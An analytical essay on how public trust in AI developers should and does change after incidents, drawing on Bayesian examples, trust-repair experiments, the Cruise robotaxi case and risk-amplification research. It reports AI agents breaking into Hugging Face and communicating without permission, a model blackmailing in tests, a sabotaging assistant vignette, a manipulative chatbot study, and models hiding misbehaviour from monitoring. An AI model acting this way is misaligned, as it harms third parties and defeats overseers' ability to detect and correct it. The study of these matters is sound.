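A steep fall in trust after one failure can be reasonable. If serious failures are rare in careful organisations and fairly common in careless ones, a single failure is strong evidence of carelessness. A year without one is only weak evidence of care, because careless organisations also go most years without one. Someone who reasoned perfectly would then lose a lot of trust at once and regain it slowly, much as Slovic thought people do.

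Whether this defence works for AI developers depends on numbers that nobody has. An invented example at least makes clear which numbers matter.

### One incident and twelve quiet years

Suppose every developer is either careful or careless, and someone who knows little about a particular developer thinks there is a 10% chance it is careless. In any year, a careless developer has a 20% chance of a serious incident and a careful one has a 2% chance.

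Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising such a probability when news arrives. It is simplest with odds, and a 10% chance of carelessness means odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the news is if the developer is careless than if it is careful. For an incident, it is 20% divided by 2%, or 10. The odds that the developer is careless become 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

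For a quiet year, the ratio is 80% divided by 98%, or about 0.82, which lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%. After an incident, the probability would take twelve quiet years in a row to fall below 10%.

People who reason this way never expect their trust to fall on average. The chance of an incident in the coming year is only 3.8%, and when weighted by probability, the small gain in trust from a quiet year exactly balances the large loss from an incident. Bayes' rule could not justify a steady loss of trust in a company through uneventful years.

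The size of the change also depends on where a person starts:

| Chance of carelessness before the news | After an incident | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 53% | 8% |
| 50% | 91% | 45% |
| 90% | 99% | 88% |

All four people treat the incident as equally strong evidence, but the admirer at 1% and the critic at 90% move by less than ten percentage points, while the two in between move by more than forty. So if a survey finds that undecided people react most, that is not by itself evidence of bias. Critics and admirers can also reason well and still disagree after hearing the same news.

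*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) points out that under Bayes' rule, making a piece of news rarer by the same factor under every hypothesis does not change how far it should shift beliefs. An incident is therefore not strong evidence simply because incidents are rare. If the yearly chance of an incident were 2% for a careless developer and 0.2% for a careful one, an incident would still raise the probability of carelessness to 53%. Quiet years, however, would be so normal for both kinds of developer that it would take 127 of them to undo one incident.

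Rarity does matter to someone who doubts the news. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a false report about a developer that had no incident. This lowers the likelihood ratio from 10 to about 7 with the original numbers, and to about 2.5 with the rarer incidents, because many of the reports would then be false. This argument does little to defend OpenAI, since both OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed the break-in.

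How strong a reaction is reasonable depends most on how often careful developers have incidents. If their yearly chance were 10% instead of 2%, one incident would raise the probability that a developer is careless to only 18%, and six years without another would undo the increase.

### When the news is a test finding

A published test finding, such as Anthropic's blackmail result, can be evidence that a developer is not careless, even though it sounds like bad news. Developers can publish only the misbehaviour they find, and careless developers look for it less. Suppose that a careful developer has a 90% chance of publishing a test finding in a given year and a careless one has a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio is two-thirds, so publication lowers the chance that the developer is careless from 10% to about 7%.

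A year without a published test finding is stronger evidence about a developer than a published finding. A careless developer has a 40% chance of publishing nothing and a careful one has a 10% chance, so a year of silence should raise the probability of carelessness from about 10% to about 31%. The estimate should change most when a developer does something unusual for a careful one, even if it makes no headlines.

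The same finding can still be bad news about the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would do real damage if it had the opportunity. Suppose also that a dangerous model misbehaves in the test 80% of the time, and that a harmless one misbehaves 40% of the time because the scenario puts so much pressure on it. If the model misbehaves, the probability that it is dangerous rises from 10% to about 18%. A reader who accepted all these numbers should trust the model less and its developer more, and would find it hard to answer a poll question that asked only about "trust in AI".

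The 90% and 60% figures are easy to dispute. Careless developers may search less for misbehaviour but have more of it to find, which would bring the figures closer together. A careful company might also keep its findings private, depending on what it stands to gain or lose by publishing. A developer also earns less credit for misbehaviour that outsiders uncover.

Real incidents are evidence about both the model and the developer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. That is another reason to distrust the models, but it doesn't excuse the company, because its containment failed under either explanation.

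### Problems with the numbers

Nobody can look up the 20% and the 2%, because there is no history of careful and careless developers from which to count failures. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the Hugging Face incident the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 test runs give a rough frequency for one company, but the argument depends on how much that frequency would differ at a more careful company.

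Uncertainty about how often careful developers fail should soften the reaction without removing it. Someone who thinks their failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10% should use the average, 6%. An incident then raises the probability that the developer is careless from 10% to 27%.

The lack of a record also weakens a common criticism of people who react to single events. Stafford's *The half life of trust* retells a story that psychologists use to illustrate the criticism. A car buyer learns from a consumer magazine that hundreds of owners find Volvos reliable, then meets someone at a party whose brother-in-law had a terrible one. Most people would reconsider buying a Volvo, although one more car barely changes the average. Stafford defends this reaction, arguing that the buyer can question the person at the party but has to take the magazine's methods on trust.

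A buyer who fully trusted the magazine should still buy the Volvo. With AI developers, though, there aren't hundreds of comparable cases to weigh against the bad one. Stafford's defence also applies fairly well, because most of the reassuring evidence comes from the developers themselves, whereas Hugging Face reported its break-in before it knew who was responsible.

The example also treats incidents as independent. If they are, each additional incident multiplies the odds of carelessness by another 10, and four incidents raise its probability from 10% to 99.9%. But Anthropic's four incidents all involved the same kind of configuration error in exercises from an outside partner. Together they justify a reaction closer to that for one incident, though somewhat stronger because the company went months without noticing the mistake.

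Failures may also cluster across companies. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* discusses an Anthropic incident alongside OpenAI's. Part of this clustering reflects timing, since Anthropic searched its records because of the OpenAI incident. But if models from many developers resort to misaligned strategies when tasks are hard, even careful developers will have incidents fairly often. Each incident is then weaker evidence about the company involved and stronger evidence about the technology.

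A quiet year is one in which nobody reported an incident, but incidents can go unnoticed, as the Hugging Face attack did at first inside OpenAI.

Suppose that careful developers detect and report 90% of their incidents and careless ones only 30%. A reported incident now raises the probability that a developer is careless from 10% to 27%, and it takes 28 years without a reported incident to bring it back to 10%. If careful developers reported every incident and careless ones reported one in ten, the public would hear of incidents equally often from both, so a report would not change the probability of carelessness. Such a large reporting gap is unlikely for attacks on outsiders, because the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did.

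Quiet years would be even less informative if a model could hide its misbehaviour. If a saboteur acts only when nobody can catch it, a clean record is about as probable for the saboteur as for a harmless model, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Quiet years are also less informative when the models are weak, because a developer whose models could not break into anything would have had no break-ins however careless it was. In both cases, good behaviour can do little to restore trust unless someone improves the monitoring or tests a more capable model.

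The example is too harsh in assuming that a careless developer stays careless. If such a developer instead had a 20% chance each year of reforming for good, and careful ones never lapsed, the probability of carelessness would fall back below 10% after five quiet years instead of twelve. Evidence of reform could speed this up, especially if outsiders can check it. Careful developers can also lapse, for instance under pressure to release a model sooner, so a record of good conduct loses value as it ages.

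These objections are mostly reasons for a smaller reaction than the original example suggests, but an incident is still more informative than a quiet year. A strong reaction to a real incident is therefore reasonable for anyone who thinks careful developers rarely have one, though the several AI incidents of 2026 have made that belief harder to hold.

### How people actually update

People seem to give more weight to behaviour that separates good people from bad ones. In *Negativity and extremity biases in impression formation* (1989), the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston called such behaviour diagnostic. Lies are diagnostic of character, and brilliant performances are diagnostic of ability. Giving more weight to lies than to honest acts, and to brilliant performances than to poor ones, therefore looks like a rough version of Bayes' rule.

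Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, found that a single principle could account for both patterns. The less common people thought a behaviour was, the more weight they gave it. But that weight should depend on whether the behaviour is more common among bad people than good ones, and some events are rare among both. People who go by rarity alone would overreact to a freak accident that could have happened to any developer.

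The evidence for diagnostic weighting is also weaker for minor misconduct. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies of moderately moral and immoral behaviour, in which Italian and American participants thought a moral person was more likely to behave badly than an immoral person was to behave well. If people see companies the same way, they should forgive a careful developer's small lapses, and they might even learn more from a modest good deed than from a modest bad one. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* found little evidence of the expected asymmetries.

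None of these studies compares people's reactions with the correct answer. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) does, using decks of cards. A computer picked one of two decks at random, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Each of 500 participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. The researchers changed the mix of suits to make the card almost worthless as evidence or nearly conclusive.

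Participants almost always revised their estimates in the right direction, but they treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreaction to underreaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they guess something in the middle.

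The pattern also appears outside card games. Basketball fans who estimated a team's chance of winning overreacted to baskets early in the game and underreacted to baskets near the end, when each one matters more. Prices in sports betting and financial markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak.

This finding is awkward for the idea that people overreact to disasters. If the strength of evidence is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign, the card experiment fits the formula

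perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

For the invented developer, this reduces the incident's likelihood ratio from 10 to about 5. The typical participant would raise the probability of carelessness from 10% to 37%, rather than to 53%, and would give slightly too much credit for each quiet year. Seven quiet years would then cancel the incident's effect, instead of twelve, so by this measure people are too forgiving.

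There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the evidence, but note that people may ignore very weak news. A year without an incident is the kind of news people ignore. Participants also reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same overall strength, which suggests that a long record of safe operation would raise trust less than it should. Someone who pays attention to the incident and never thinks about the years without one will stay distrustful for much longer than they would under Bayes' rule, even if their first reaction was too mild.

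The assumption that people know which way the evidence points is also doubtful for test findings. Participants knew that a spade favoured the deck with more spades, but a reader who sees a headline about blackmail has no similar rule to apply. The reader may hold against the developer a finding that should count slightly in its favour, which is a worse error than misjudging the strength of the evidence.

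People may also seek out the wrong news. In an earlier version of the paper by Augenblick and colleagues, participants could pay to see up to three cards. When the cards were nearly worthless, most participants bought at least one, although buying none was best. When the cards were informative enough to justify buying all three, 81% bought fewer. Similarly, people might follow minor stories about a chatbot's odd behaviour but skip a thorough investigation.

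Real news is more complicated than a card, which may change how people react to it. Bastianello and Imas (2026) argue in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* that when people neglect several features of a problem at once, they can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. Readers of news about an incident could neglect many features, such as how many tests the developer ran and whether it had turned off its usual safeguards.

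How strongly people react also depends on the question they ask themselves. Carnegie Mellon University describes an experiment, *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, that gave people the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden fact or to predict a future outcome. They underreacted when inferring and overreacted when predicting. After a sabotage incident, the hidden fact would be whether the developer is careless, and the future outcome would be whether it has another incident soon.

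Those questions have very different correct answers. In the original example, one incident raises the probability that the developer is careless from 10% to 53%, but raises the chance of an incident in the following year only from 3.8% to about 11%. Someone who hears of a single break-in may therefore be reasoning well in concluding that the developer is probably careless, but needs more evidence to conclude that another break-in is probably only months away.

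## Admitted errors, concealed errors and false alarms

How much trust a developer loses after an incident depends partly on whether it recognised the danger in time and whether it told anyone. Eiser and White modelled this with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals. In a classic experiment, someone sits in a dark room and says whether a tiny light has just come on. If the light is on, saying yes is a hit and saying no is a miss. If it is off, saying yes is a false alarm and saying no is an all-clear.

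People who manage hazards have the same task, except that they must detect danger instead of a light. A doctor can miss a cancer, or raise a false alarm by mistaking a harmless growth for one. Eiser and White proposed that the public judges such people by how well they tell danger from safety, whether they tend to call something dangerous or safe when unsure, and how open they are afterwards. They expected managers to gain trust by being accurate, cautious and open.

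### The power plant experiment

Eiser and White tested these predictions with events at a nuclear power plant. Judging by the statistics, 64 people took part. Each read descriptions of eight events, one open and one closed example of each outcome, and rated how far each event would change their trust in the plant's managers, on a scale from -3 to +3. In the open false alarm, managers shut the plant down and warned residents of an incident, but the warning system was faulty. In the closed one, managers evacuated staff over a suspected fire and told nobody outside, since there was no fire. In the open miss, managers admitted they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic release.

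| Events | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Open | +0.22 |
| Closed | -0.80 |
| Cautious (hits and false alarms) | +0.37 |
| Risky (misses and all-clears) | about -0.95 |
| Correct (hits and all-clears) | -0.19 |
| Incorrect (misses and false alarms) | -0.39 |

The working paper gives -1.96 for the risky decisions, which is almost certainly a mistake. Each pair of rows divides the same eight events in half, so every pair must have the same midpoint. That midpoint is -0.29 for the open and closed events and for the correct and incorrect ones, so the figure for the risky decisions should be about -0.95.

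Caution and openness both strongly affected trust, but being right had no statistically significant effect, mainly because the open false alarm raised trust more than the open hit did. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, called this the "False Alarm Effect". Even the closed false alarm did not lower trust. The closed miss did by far the most damage, and the open miss did much less, despite the toxic release.

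A covered-up miss could have the worst average effect on trust without being uniquely damaging. If the effects of openness, caution and correctness simply added up, an open miss would change trust by about -0.5 and a closed one by about -1.6. The closed miss would come last because it combines all three faults. Later evidence favours this simpler explanation. White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, pooled three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. All three judgements mattered, and together they explained 43% of the variation in trust on average, but the extra effects of particular combinations were weak and contradictory. So openness helps, but there is no good evidence that it helps more after a miss than after other outcomes.

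Openness also seems to prevent losses of trust more than it produces gains. The average gain from the open events was small. Conchie and Burns found a similar pattern among student nurses, whose trust in managers rose less after open communication about risks than it fell when communication was lacking.

Participants knew about every "closed" event, so the experiment measured how much trust is lost when a cover-up fails. An error that stays hidden does not reduce trust, and on the rough figures above, a manager who cared only about reputation would do better to hide a miss if the chance of exposure were below about one in three. Each combination had only one example, so the wording may account for some of the differences, although Eiser and White report much the same pattern for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and drug licensing.

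### How long false alarms stay popular

A false alarm probably raises trust because it shows that managers will accept the losses from a shutdown to protect people. Eiser and White doubted that trust would keep rising after repeated false alarms, but their study did not test this because participants judged only one event at a time.

Research on weather forecasting offers a partial answer. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people received overnight temperature forecasts with advice on when to spread salt. False alarms made up 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) for one group and 38 of 56 (68%) for another. The second group trusted the warnings less, followed them less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, but so was the difference in accuracy. Both groups tolerated far more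 false alarms than correct warnings, so people may lose patience gradually.

The benefit also depends on what is lost by taking the precaution and who bears the loss. *The police officer's terrorist dilemma* (White, Cohrs and Göritz, 2007) gave 1,153 people scenarios in which a police officer had to decide whether to shoot a suspected terrorist. Here correct decisions did raise trust, and so did the decision to shoot. But people with strongly authoritarian views still trusted police who mistakenly shot an unarmed suspect, while people with weakly authoritarian views lost no trust in officers who failed to prevent a minor attack. How people judge an error depends on which error they fear more. If a developer holds back a useful model that turns out to be harmless, people who worry about AI will probably approve, but those waiting for the model may not.

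### Apology, denial and "no comment"

An apology is not always the most effective response. According to Fuoli et al., crisis communication specialists have generally recommended apologising, but experiments on trust between individuals have found that denial sometimes works better.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 200 students a video of a job interview with a tax accountant. The interviewer had heard that she filed an incorrect tax return in her last job. The accusation was either that she didn't know the tax rules, a failure of competence, or that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and took full responsibility, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found her guilty or innocent.

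In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) added a third response, declining to say whether the accusation was true. In one of their experiments, 241 students in Singapore watched fictional news reports about a chief executive who had asked staff to take a 10% pay cut and promised to give up some shares himself. A newspaper article then alleged that he had received the shares anyway, either because he had misunderstood his contract or because he had misled everyone.

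The table shows how much integrity people thought the accused person had. The questions differed slightly between the accountant and the executive, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| Accused person | Alleged failure | Apology | Denial | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, guilt unsettled | Competence | 5.32 | 4.27 | |
| | Integrity | 2.73 | 4.39 | |
| Accountant, found guilty | Competence | 4.60 | 2.62 | |
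| | Integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 | |
| Chief executive, guilt unsettled | Competence | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| | Integrity | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

Apologizing repaired trust better than denial after failures of competence, but denial worked better after failures of integrity, as long as nobody knew the truth. Kim and colleagues argue that people hold one dishonest act against a person more than one incompetent act, so an apology can help after a mistake by promising to correct it, but after a dishonest act it only confirms the dishonesty.

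The results for the guilty accountant are more troubling. Lying about an honest error badly damaged her integrity rating, but lying about deliberate cheating made almost no difference to that rating, which was already very low. Denying the cheating did make people less willing to hire her (2.82 after a denial, 4.07 after an apology). When she apologised for cheating and the investigation then cleared her, her integrity score was 3.39, compared with 5.30 if she had denied it.

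"No comment" was never the best response. The executive who used it after an alleged failure of competence did worse than if he had denied the accusation. Ferrin and colleagues note that people can have good reasons for saying nothing, such as legal advice or an unfinished investigation, but citing legal issues didn't help the executive much.

These were first impressions of strangers. Kim and colleagues suggest that future research look at responses open only to organisations, such as dismissing staff or creating an oversight committee. The advantage of denial was much smaller for the executive than for the accountant, so it may be smaller still for a company that reporters and regulators are already investigating.

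AI developers find this difficult because the same failure can look like a mistake or a deliberate choice. The accountant's tax return was equally wrong in both versions. When OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June 2026, they may have misjudged the danger, or the company may have cared more about finishing the test. An admission should reassure people who believe the staff misjudged the danger, but those who believe OpenAI knowingly took the risk will take it as a confession. Denying the failure would have been reckless in either case, because Hugging Face had records of the intruder's credentials.

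### Who tells the story first

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". In experiments since the 1990s, mock jurors found defendants more credible and were less likely to convict them when the defence brought up the incriminating evidence first.

Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, tested whether companies benefit from disclosing a problem themselves. They showed 65 Dutch students a newspaper article about an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version the company had announced the side effect itself, and in the other an outside agency had exposed it. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read that the company had announced the side effect, 59% (20 of 34) ordered the CD-ROM, compared with 13% (4 of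 31) of the others.

The difference is surprisingly large for such a small change, but with so few students its true size is very uncertain. Ordering a free disc is also only a small commitment. Still, neither version of the article accused the company of hiding anything, so revealing bad news first seems to help even when there is no known cover-up. Fennis and Stroebe suggest two reasons. People expect companies to protect themselves, so a confession surprises them and makes the company look honest. And when an outsider breaks the news, people may infer that the company had tried to hide it and must have thought it serious.

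In two further experiments, coming forward helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. Well-regarded companies fared about the same whoever broke the news. Most people already have little trust in AI developers, so developers should benefit from coming forward. However, *Weathering the crisis* (2016), a study of crisis messages, found that stealing thunder worked when readers were not explicitly aware of an intent to persuade them. This suggests that a polished announcement about a company's own candour could spoil the effect.

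A company that speaks early often doesn't yet know what happened, but it can still explain why it is going public and how it found the problem. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such explanations in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted a donation from a banned source. Some read only that he had admitted it. Others also read why he had decided to go public, or how his team had found the problem. Across six experiments, both kinds of explanation made the person who confessed seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert. Anthropic's first report on its real incidents gave the second kind by describing the search that had found them.

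### Cruise in October 2023

The case of the robotaxi company Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, shows how giving only a partial account of a failure can lead people to question a company's honesty as well as its competence. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

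Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's permits to operate without human drivers, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide.

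Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, gave a less sinister account in January 2024. Staff had meant to disclose the dragging by showing regulators the full video, but internet problems probably interrupted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators, but it did find that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed their car for the original collision.

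By then the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

In Eiser and White's terms, the car's software made a miss, because it treated moving as safe when a person was underneath. Cruise told everyone about the collision, for which a human driver was mainly to blame, but left out the part for which its own car was to blame. A full account on the first day would still have been bad news, and regulators might have suspended the permits anyway, since the cars' safety was one of their stated reasons. General Motors also cited the cost of the business and growing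 competition when it withdrew. So we can't use Cruise's collapse to measure how much harm concealment does, and the case is better evidence of how officials reacted than of how the public did. It does show that leaving out facts can do much of the same damage as lying, whatever the staff intended.

### Sorting the AI revelations

A developer that catches misbehaviour in its own tests and publishes it has an open hit, as Anthropic did with its blackmail experiment. Learning of an attack from the victim, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, counts as a miss. OpenAI's admission made this an open miss, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so the only thing OpenAI could disclose first was who was responsible. Anthropic's real incidents fall somewhere between, because it missed them when they happened but later found and reported them itself.

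The power plant results suggest that Anthropic should have lost little trust over the blackmail finding, or even gained some. They also suggest that OpenAI should have lost less trust by its admission than it would have if an outsider had identified its agents. But the division into admitted errors, concealed errors and false alarms fits AI less neatly than it fits a power plant.

A developer can make both right and wrong judgements during one incident. In May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating without permission, which was a hit, but staff let the test continue after the June alert, which was a miss. The public learned about both only in late August. A reader who had credited OpenAI with openness in July could reasonably have then considered it less open.

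Catching a problem is also different from acting on it. In the power plant's open false alarm, taking the warning seriously meant shutting the plant down. An AI developer can publish an alarming test finding and keep selling the model. The developer loses little by publishing such a warning and may even gain sales, because a model that could be dangerous also sounds powerful. Readers who suspect this have little reason to give the developer the credit that people gave the plant's managers.

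People may also never learn whether a test finding was a hit or a false alarm. The experimenter in the dark room knows whether the light was on, but when a model threatens an imaginary executive, nobody knows whether it would threaten a real one. If the developer responds by withholding the model, that question may never be answered.

The biggest difference is that a model, unlike a light, might try to stay hidden. A developer could then give an honest and open all-clear and still be wrong, and people would have to decide how much its openness should count.

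## How distrust spreads from one system or company to others

Someone who read in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face could have stopped trusting only those agents. Or they could have started to doubt ChatGPT too, other developers such as Anthropic and Google, or the software their hospital uses to read X-rays.

Spillover is the loss of trust in systems and companies that had no part in an event. Distrust can spread from one model to its developer and the developer's other products, from one developer to the whole industry, and from one use of AI to all AI. Some of this is reasonable, since developers build their models in similar ways. But if the public treats all developers alike, careful companies lose trust because of another company's mistakes.

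### From the model to the company

People seem to blame a company for what its AI does, but less than they would if an employee had done the same thing. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites studies in which people blamed a service robot for a mistake less than they blamed the firm that deployed it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) describes research on brand scandals in which people judged a company less harshly when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm, because they held the algorithm less responsible.

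AI developers may get less of this leniency than a bank or a shop would, because a bank can say that it bought the faulty system, whereas a developer such as OpenAI built it.

### From one AI to others

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 people to test how far the public generalises from a government's mistakes. In one, 205 Americans read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), whether an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong.

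The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Similar studies found almost the same difference in a representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology. In a study of 502 people, participants thought algorithms that did the same job were more alike than people who did it (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this perceived similarity accounted for most of the effect. Knowing more about AI did not change the effect.

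The table gives the expected likelihood of failure in three further studies, each of which added a condition.

| People | Algorithm to algorithm | Person to person | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | 5.28 | 4.39 | 4.64 (algorithm to an algorithm described as very different) |
| 304 | 5.39 | 4.60 | 4.30 (algorithm to an algorithm that only assists a person) |
| 299 | 5.14 | 4.46 | 4.21 (company to company) |

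Every group in these studies read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect a belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people, regardless of what happened in Arkansas. The study of 403 people makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted when participants learned that the algorithms differed. However, the researchers told participants that the algorithms shared "very few similarities", which comes close to telling them not to generalise.

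Frontier developers would struggle to use either remedy in the table. Their models probably resemble one another more than benefit calculators from different contractors do. Human oversight is a weak reassurance after the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

Manoli and colleagues tested something much closer to sabotage than a mistaken benefit calculation. Some participants read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software onto its employer's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This badly disrupted its coworkers' work, and many of them were in trouble for poor performance. Other participants read that the assistant had installed ordinary software. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others like it were to act immorally.

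In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. Those who read about the sabotage rated chatbot assistants in general 3.93 on average, compared with 2.74 among those who read the harmless version. For human assistants, the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The effect of reading about sabotage did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

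The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and included questions about AIs and humans in general. Sabotage by an AI raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, about 0.8 standard deviations judging by the published figures. This increase was roughly two-fifths of the sabotage's effect on the rating of Ezal itself. Sabotage by a human left the rating of humans in general almost unchanged, at 4.15 compared with 4.05.

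Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, which is a little strong. Even after reading about the sabotage, people expected less immorality from AIs than from humans. They also know many humans, so one more story should hardly change their view of humanity, while someone with little experience of AI can learn more from a single case. The experiment shows that opinions of AI change more easily, but not whether they change too much. It also measured expectations immediately after one short story, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

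In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans each ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as productivity or data privacy. The participants didn't know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to push them towards something harmful. About half saw warnings during the conversation that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics. Afterwards the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been doing.

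Participants had rated AI assistants in general before the conversation, and did so again at the end:

| Belief about AI assistants (1 to 7) | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 to 5.04 | 5.22 to 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 to 4.54 | 4.61 to 4.18 |
| They are honest about their aims | 5.03 to 4.52 | 4.83 to 4.26 |
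| I would act on their advice unchecked | 3.29 to 2.99 | 3.47 to 3.07 |

All of these falls were statistically significant except the drop from 4.60 to 4.54. Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI whether or not people had seen the warnings. But both groups knew about the manipulation by the time they gave their second ratings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of learning about the manipulation. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with manipulation.

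People also generalise from one task to another. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study that found people expect AI to struggle with the same problems as humans. When an AI fails at something a human would find easy, they conclude too much about its abilities at other tasks. A professional hired to test one company's security would easily leave an uninvolved company alone, so readers who learn that AI agents didn't may decide that AI is unfit for jobs unrelated to hacking.

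Distrust can also spread from one person to others in the same profession. Eiser and White asked people how much they trusted doctors in general before and after reading about decisions by individual doctors. When a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably, and trust in doctors in general also fell, though somewhat less. Eiser and White give no figures and call the finding preliminary. They argue that people trust doctors because of their role, so one doctor's mistake casts doubt on the system that qualifies all of them. AI developers have no common licence, but they use similar training methods and some of the same outside evaluators, so one developer's failure could cast doubt on others.

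### The social amplification of risk

These experiments gave each person one account of one event. Real news reaches people through journalists, campaigners, officials and friends, who can all change its meaning. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, the best-known account of this process, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some events that experts consider minor have enormous consequences.

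Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released probably killed nobody, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant. Distrust also spread to the whole nuclear industry, which faced stricter regulation and stronger public opposition, and reactors operated less around the world. Kasperson and colleagues thought the accident might even have made people more worried about other complex technologies, such as chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering.

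How far distrust spreads depends partly on an event's signal value, which is how much it seems to reveal about the chance of similar or worse events. A train crash that kills dozens of people can have little signal value because everyone already knows that trains occasionally crash, while a harmless accident with an unfamiliar technology can have a lot. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but it had high signal value because it suggested that AI agents could attack a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which implies that worse events could follow.

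Kasperson and colleagues compared the people and organisations that pass on news of a risk to amplifiers, which can make a signal louder or quieter. These people and organisations select some facts and drop others, add conclusions, and attach symbols such as "big business". Experts can begin this selection themselves. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called EDB while the public was intensely concerned about contaminated food and water. The agency knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure, but it concentrated on food and water, so journalists and politicians heard about those routes from the start and not about air.

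A developer's incident report is in the same position. Much of what journalists could write about the attack came from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and they had another story when attorneys general demanded documents. Attention can also fade when a danger is real. Kasperson and colleagues cited indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that drew very little public interest. An AI incident that harms a small company and produces no documents could also get little attention.

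Amplification causes what Kasperson and colleagues call secondary impacts, including lost sales, higher insurance costs and new regulation. *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) describes them as ripples that can spread far beyond the original event. One of the most lasting is stigma, which leads people to avoid a place, product or company because they associate it with danger, without weighing the evidence each time. A stigma attached to the word "AI" would affect a hospital scanner as well as a hacking agent, although the two may have almost nothing in common.

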